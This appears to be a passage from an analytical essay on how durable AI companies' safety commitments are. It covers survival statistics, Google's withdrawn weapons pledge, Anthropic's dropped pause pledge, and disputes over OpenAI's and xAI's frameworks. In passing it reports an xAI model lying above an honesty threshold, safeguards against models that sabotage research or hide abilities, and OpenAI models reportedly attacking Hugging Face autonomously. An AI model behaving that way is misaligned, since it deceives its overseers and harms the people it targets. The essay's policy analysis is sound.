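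An ordinary success rate would not count the companies that a campaign deters from publishing a safety framework. Suppose campaigners attack the frameworks of five companies and one company strengthens its framework, which is a success rate of 20%. If the attacks also persuade two other companies to drop plans for their first frameworks, the campaign has strengthened one framework and prevented two, and the abandoned plans will probably never become public.

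## How long concessions last

A success rate counts a concession on the day the company makes it, but its value depends on what the company does afterwards. A concession can end in three ways:

- Withdrawal: the company openly removes the promise or stops the practice.
- Rewriting: the company keeps the document but changes the wording so that it requires less.
- Non-observance: the text stays the same and the company doesn't follow it.

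Withdrawal of a policy is the easiest change to date, while a rewrite is harder to spot because the company still has a policy. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and stopped evaluating models specifically for their power to persuade people. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other policies, such as limits on using its tools for political campaigning. The same revision added categories for models that might copy themselves or hide their abilities. Because the framework stayed in place, finding these changes requires comparing the two versions for both deletions and additions.

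Non-observance can go unnoticed for months, and companies usually dispute it when someone does notice.

### Measuring survival when most cases are recent

Most concessions by AI companies are less than three years old, so some of those still in force will end later. Counting how many have survived so far makes concessions look more durable than they are.

In an invented example, an analyst has records of ten concessions. Two ended at month 6, and one ended at month 18. Three are still in force but only 9 months old, and the other four are still in force after more than 18 months. Seven of the ten are in force, which gives a naive survival rate of 70%, but the three young concessions have not yet reached month 18. Leaving them out gives four out of seven, or 57%, which is too low because it ignores that all three lasted past month 6, when two others ended.

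Statisticians solve this problem with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each concession for as long as it was observed. Each time a concession ends, the analyst calculates what share of the concessions then under observation survived, and multiplies these shares together.

| Month | Under observation | Ended | Share that survived | Estimated survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 80% | 80% |
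| 18 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |

The estimate of 64% is very uncertain, because with ten cases the margin of error is about 34 percentage points either way. All ten concessions lasted 6 months and 80% of them lasted the next 12, so they were in force for an average of 6 + 0.8 × 12 = 15.6 of the first 18 months. An estimate of how many months a campaign gained should use a figure like this instead of assuming that the concession is permanent.

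The method assumes that young concessions will fail at the same rate as older ones did. This is doubtful in AI, where a change of government or a new competitor can affect every company at once. If five companies drop similar promises in the same year, that is closer to one event than to five. It helps to record the date each concession ended as well as its age.

California's SB 53 also complicates the count, because it turned some voluntary reporting into a legal duty in January 2026. When a law replaces a voluntary promise, the analyst should stop observing the promise on that date without counting it as a failure, as with the three young concessions.

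### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI weapons is one of the few AI concessions with a known beginning and end. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) traces the pledge to an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Much of the pressure came from Google's own staff, so the case is better evidence of how long a concession can last than of what outsiders can win.

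Pichai published Google's AI principles in June 2018. They ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*. Google removed the pledge on Tuesday, 4 February 2025, after about 80 months (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025).

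Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, established from screenshots that Google had deleted a whole passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles. Google kept a reference to human rights but weakened it. The old principles ruled out technologies whose purpose contravened human rights, while the new ones promise due diligence to align with human rights. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, since due diligence can turn up problems, but the new wording doesn't rule anything out.

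Google justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. Fortune emphasised that the change came only weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which Pichai had attended. The timing is consistent with Google wanting to please the new administration, but also with a longer shift towards military work among technology companies.

The pledge constrained Google at least once while it lasted, when, by Turner's account, Google abandoned its bid for a $10 billion contract. Fourteen months after removing the pledge, Google signed the Pentagon contract that its staff had campaigned against. Keeping the pledge might have prevented that deal, or Google's leaders might have already decided to pursue military work and removed the pledge because it no longer matched their plans. Either way, 80 months of restraint was a substantial gain.

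### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities and listed the safeguards a model would need on reaching each one. Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. It dropped this pledge 29 months later, in version 3.0 of the policy.

The company had already loosened the pledge once. The first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the versions for the research organisation GovAI, concludes that the commitments had therefore always been conditional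 in principle. An analyst could say that the original pledge lasted 13 months before Anthropic rewrote it and 29 months before Anthropic withdrew it.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company kept the safeguards it already used against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models became a recommendation. In place of the obligation to pause, Anthropic promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes as "not hard commitments". In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

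People at Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Kaplan, the chief scientist, stressed competition. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited tests too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model was dangerous, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that no company could achieve alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, focused mainly on flaws in the original design. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) explains that Anthropic's leaders thought their models would probably cross the next thresholds within about two years. Meeting the required standard by then would have meant pausing, potentially for years, while competitors continued.

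These accounts don't fully agree. The new policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which every company would be safer if all of them slowed down, but any company that did so alone would fall behind. Karnofsky doesn't regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. The most credible part of Karnofsky's account is the admission, unflattering to Anthropic, that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite conclusion could have forced a pause. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable judgements, but outsiders have little way to check.

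Karnofsky had also been pushing for the change for about a year, so its cause probably predates the news of February 2026. Recent events could still have affected the timing.

Anthropic volunteered this pledge. Karnofsky had worked with METR to develop and promote the idea of such policies, but no campaign forced the company to adopt one. The loss of the pledge is therefore evidence about voluntary promises, not about concessions that outsiders won. A company may abandon a concession sooner than a voluntary promise if it never wanted to make it, or keep it longer if the people who demanded it are still watching.

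SB 53 did not protect Anthropic's pause pledge, because the company had put its legal commitments in a different document. When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said that the framework would satisfy the law and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not "quietly" abandon their safety practices. Two months later it publicly dropped the pledge, which the law allowed. Gallagher objects that the compliance framework defines levels of risk but does not bind the company to any particular safeguard at each level.

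### Rules that companies kept on paper

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so because the model had passed all the relevant test thresholds and the company could not rule out that it was dangerous. The Midas Project alleged that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, such as protection against a model that sabotages research or hides what it can do, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

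OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company was "activating the associated safeguards", but it describes the cybersecurity safeguards as measures to disrupt "threat actors", meaning people who misuse the model. In response to the complaint, OpenAI said its framework required the misalignment safeguards only when strong cyber abilities were combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

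The reply has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. In April 2025 it had already listed better evaluations of this ability as work to be done. Second, it published its clarification together with the model that needed it. If OpenAI had intended the narrower reading all along, an earlier internal document should show it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original wording was clear. OpenAI maintained that it had complied with SB 53, and no court or regulator has publicly settled the question.

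The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which makes it hard to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. At least one of them was newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, Nolan (2026) asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer directly, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers. Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition put the models at that level, but acknowledged that it left room for dispute.

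A week after xAI published its honesty threshold, one of its models lied more often than the threshold allowed, and xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. Gallagher counters that the risk of losing control of a model is greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. Very little could have changed within a week, so xAI had either meant to make an exception and not written it down, or ignored its own rule. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the 50% limit. Gallagher calls this figure an honesty rate, but it must be the share of lies if it fell below the threshold. xAI may have made that model slightly more honest to meet the threshold, or the result may be a coincidence. This account comes from the group that complained about xAI, although its scores and dates are easier to check than its interpretation.

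For both companies, an analyst should check when the exception first appeared in writing. An exception that was in the rule from the start is part of the rule. If it first appeared at the release or after a complaint, the company has in effect changed the rule without editing the document.

### What makes a concession last

Of the factors that might affect how long a concession lasts, cost has the best evidence. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic kept the safeguards that it had already put in place at what it called "reasonable costs", and dropped the pledge that might have stopped its development for years. Because the same company made both decisions in one document on the same day, differences in leadership, politics or public attention can't explain why one promise survived and the other did not. But the surviving safeguards were also more specific and already in use, and either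 fact might have helped them last.

Hermle and Leicht predicted in July 2024, based on their argument about investors, that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Anthropic's withdrawal 19 months later fits the prediction, as does the AI Safety Index's finding that three other leading companies had weakened or dropped similar pledges. The prediction is hard to disprove, though, because anyone can say that a surviving promise has not become inconvenient yet. Anthropic's remaining safeguards are a partial counterexample, since the company kept them even though they took work from many departments and sometimes blocked customers' harmless requests. The public explanations also emphasized competitors more than investors, although a company that falls behind its competitors would soon have trouble with its investors too.

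OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is a stronger counterexample. After the Hugging Face attack and early signs that a new model called Astra might reach the Critical level, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Six months earlier, Karnofsky had written that no leading company would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. Two weeks may not count as significant, and a serious accident and an official investigation gave OpenAI reasons to stop that had little to do with its framework. Still, the episode shows that a company can accept an expensive delay when the danger looks immediate. OpenAI also said it would revise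 the framework, so the promise to halt may change again.

A promise's legal force affects how a company can get out of it. SB 53 makes it riskier for the largest developers to break their promises or quietly rewrite them, but it doesn't stop them from openly replacing a strict rule with a weaker one. The attorneys general's conditions for OpenAI are harder to escape because the company can't end that agreement alone.

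The threat of enforcement also matters. SB 53's maximum penalty is a tiny sum for OpenAI, which Gallagher reports was worth $730 billion. After the February complaint, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. After the July attack, it announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in November. A company may conclude from this that an accident is far more dangerous to it than a breach of its own rules.

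A simple comparison of how long legal duties and voluntary promises last would exaggerate the law's effect. Karnofsky observes that legislators find it much easier to require things that AI companies already do. Legal duties may therefore last longer partly because legislators chose duties that companies could easily meet.

Concessions that outsiders can verify can look less durable than those they can't, because breaches are easier to find. Suppose companies break one promise in five, whether or not outsiders can check it. An analyst will find breaches in 20% of the promises that outsiders can check and none in the rest. The complaints against OpenAI and xAI were possible because the companies had published test results and safety reports, but the UK AI Security Institute's early access to Google's models could lapse without anyone outside noticing.

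Verification may still improve compliance, but only if the verifier is independent and the rule requires something substantial. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a model is released. Gallagher adds that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant with its legal framework, because the framework is easy to satisfy. Anthropic's new policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances, though version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to ask for more reviews and approve the reviewers.

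One-off concessions are more secure than recurring duties. OpenAI could not easily bind its former employees again after releasing them from their exit agreements. A duty to publish a safety report with every model gives a company a new chance to fail at each release. If it complies 95% of the time and the releases are independent, it has about a 60% chance of complying ten times in a row. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would prevent rushed testing. But repetition can also help a duty last, because a company that publishes a report every few months will have staff and procedures for it.

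A conditional promise, such as a pledge to pause, requires almost nothing of a company until its condition is met. Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months without ever forcing a pause, so its age was a poor guide to its strength. An analyst should count how often a promise has required something the company would rather not do, as well as how long it has existed. By the first measure, Google's weapons pledge was stronger, since it led the company to give up a large contract.

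Continued monitoring reliably helps outsiders discover that a company has ended a promise, but it is less clear that monitoring prevents companies from ending them. Journalists noticed almost at once when Google deleted its pledge, and Google did not restore it. The best evidence that publicity can preserve a practice comes from inside Anthropic, which published a report on its safeguards in 2025. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues later proposed weakening a safeguard, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This discouraged changes that increased risk but did not forbid them. This is one employee's recollection, but campaigners could support the mechanism it describes with little effort by reading each update and asking about the differences.

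### When a company should change its promise

Companies are sometimes right to drop a promise. Karnofsky argues that they wrote their early policies with little idea of how the technology would develop, and that a rigid rule can lead staff to satisfy its wording while neglecting more useful work. For example, Anthropic's focus on preventing theft of its models may have taken effort away from ordinary security improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without strongly presuming that changing a policy is bad.

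Williams and Freund came to a similar view after a negative first reaction. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use its escape clause, or drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought it better to admit that the company would not keep its promise than to pretend it would. They also saw costs in dropping the pledge. A company that breaks a clear pledge to pause invites public criticism and perhaps regulation, whereas one that publishes a report admitting high risk may get much less attention. Other companies could also copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

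The argument for honesty is strong, but it applies to any promise a company has decided not to keep. If analysts always accepted it, they could never count a withdrawal as a loss. It is more useful to ask whether the new rule serves the old rule's purpose at least as well, and whether the company made the change before or after the old rule became inconvenient.

The timing of Anthropic's revisions has been mixed. It restructured its policy before reaching the highest thresholds, which is better than waiting until a pause was due. But on 10 February 2026 it acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had also narrowed its stricter security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated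 insiders in May 2025, the month it first activated that standard. Both changes may have been sensible, and shortly before the February change Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model, which partly overlapped with the analysis the old threshold would have required. Even so, a company that relaxes a rule just as the rule begins to apply should have to give better evidence for the change than one that revises it years in advance.
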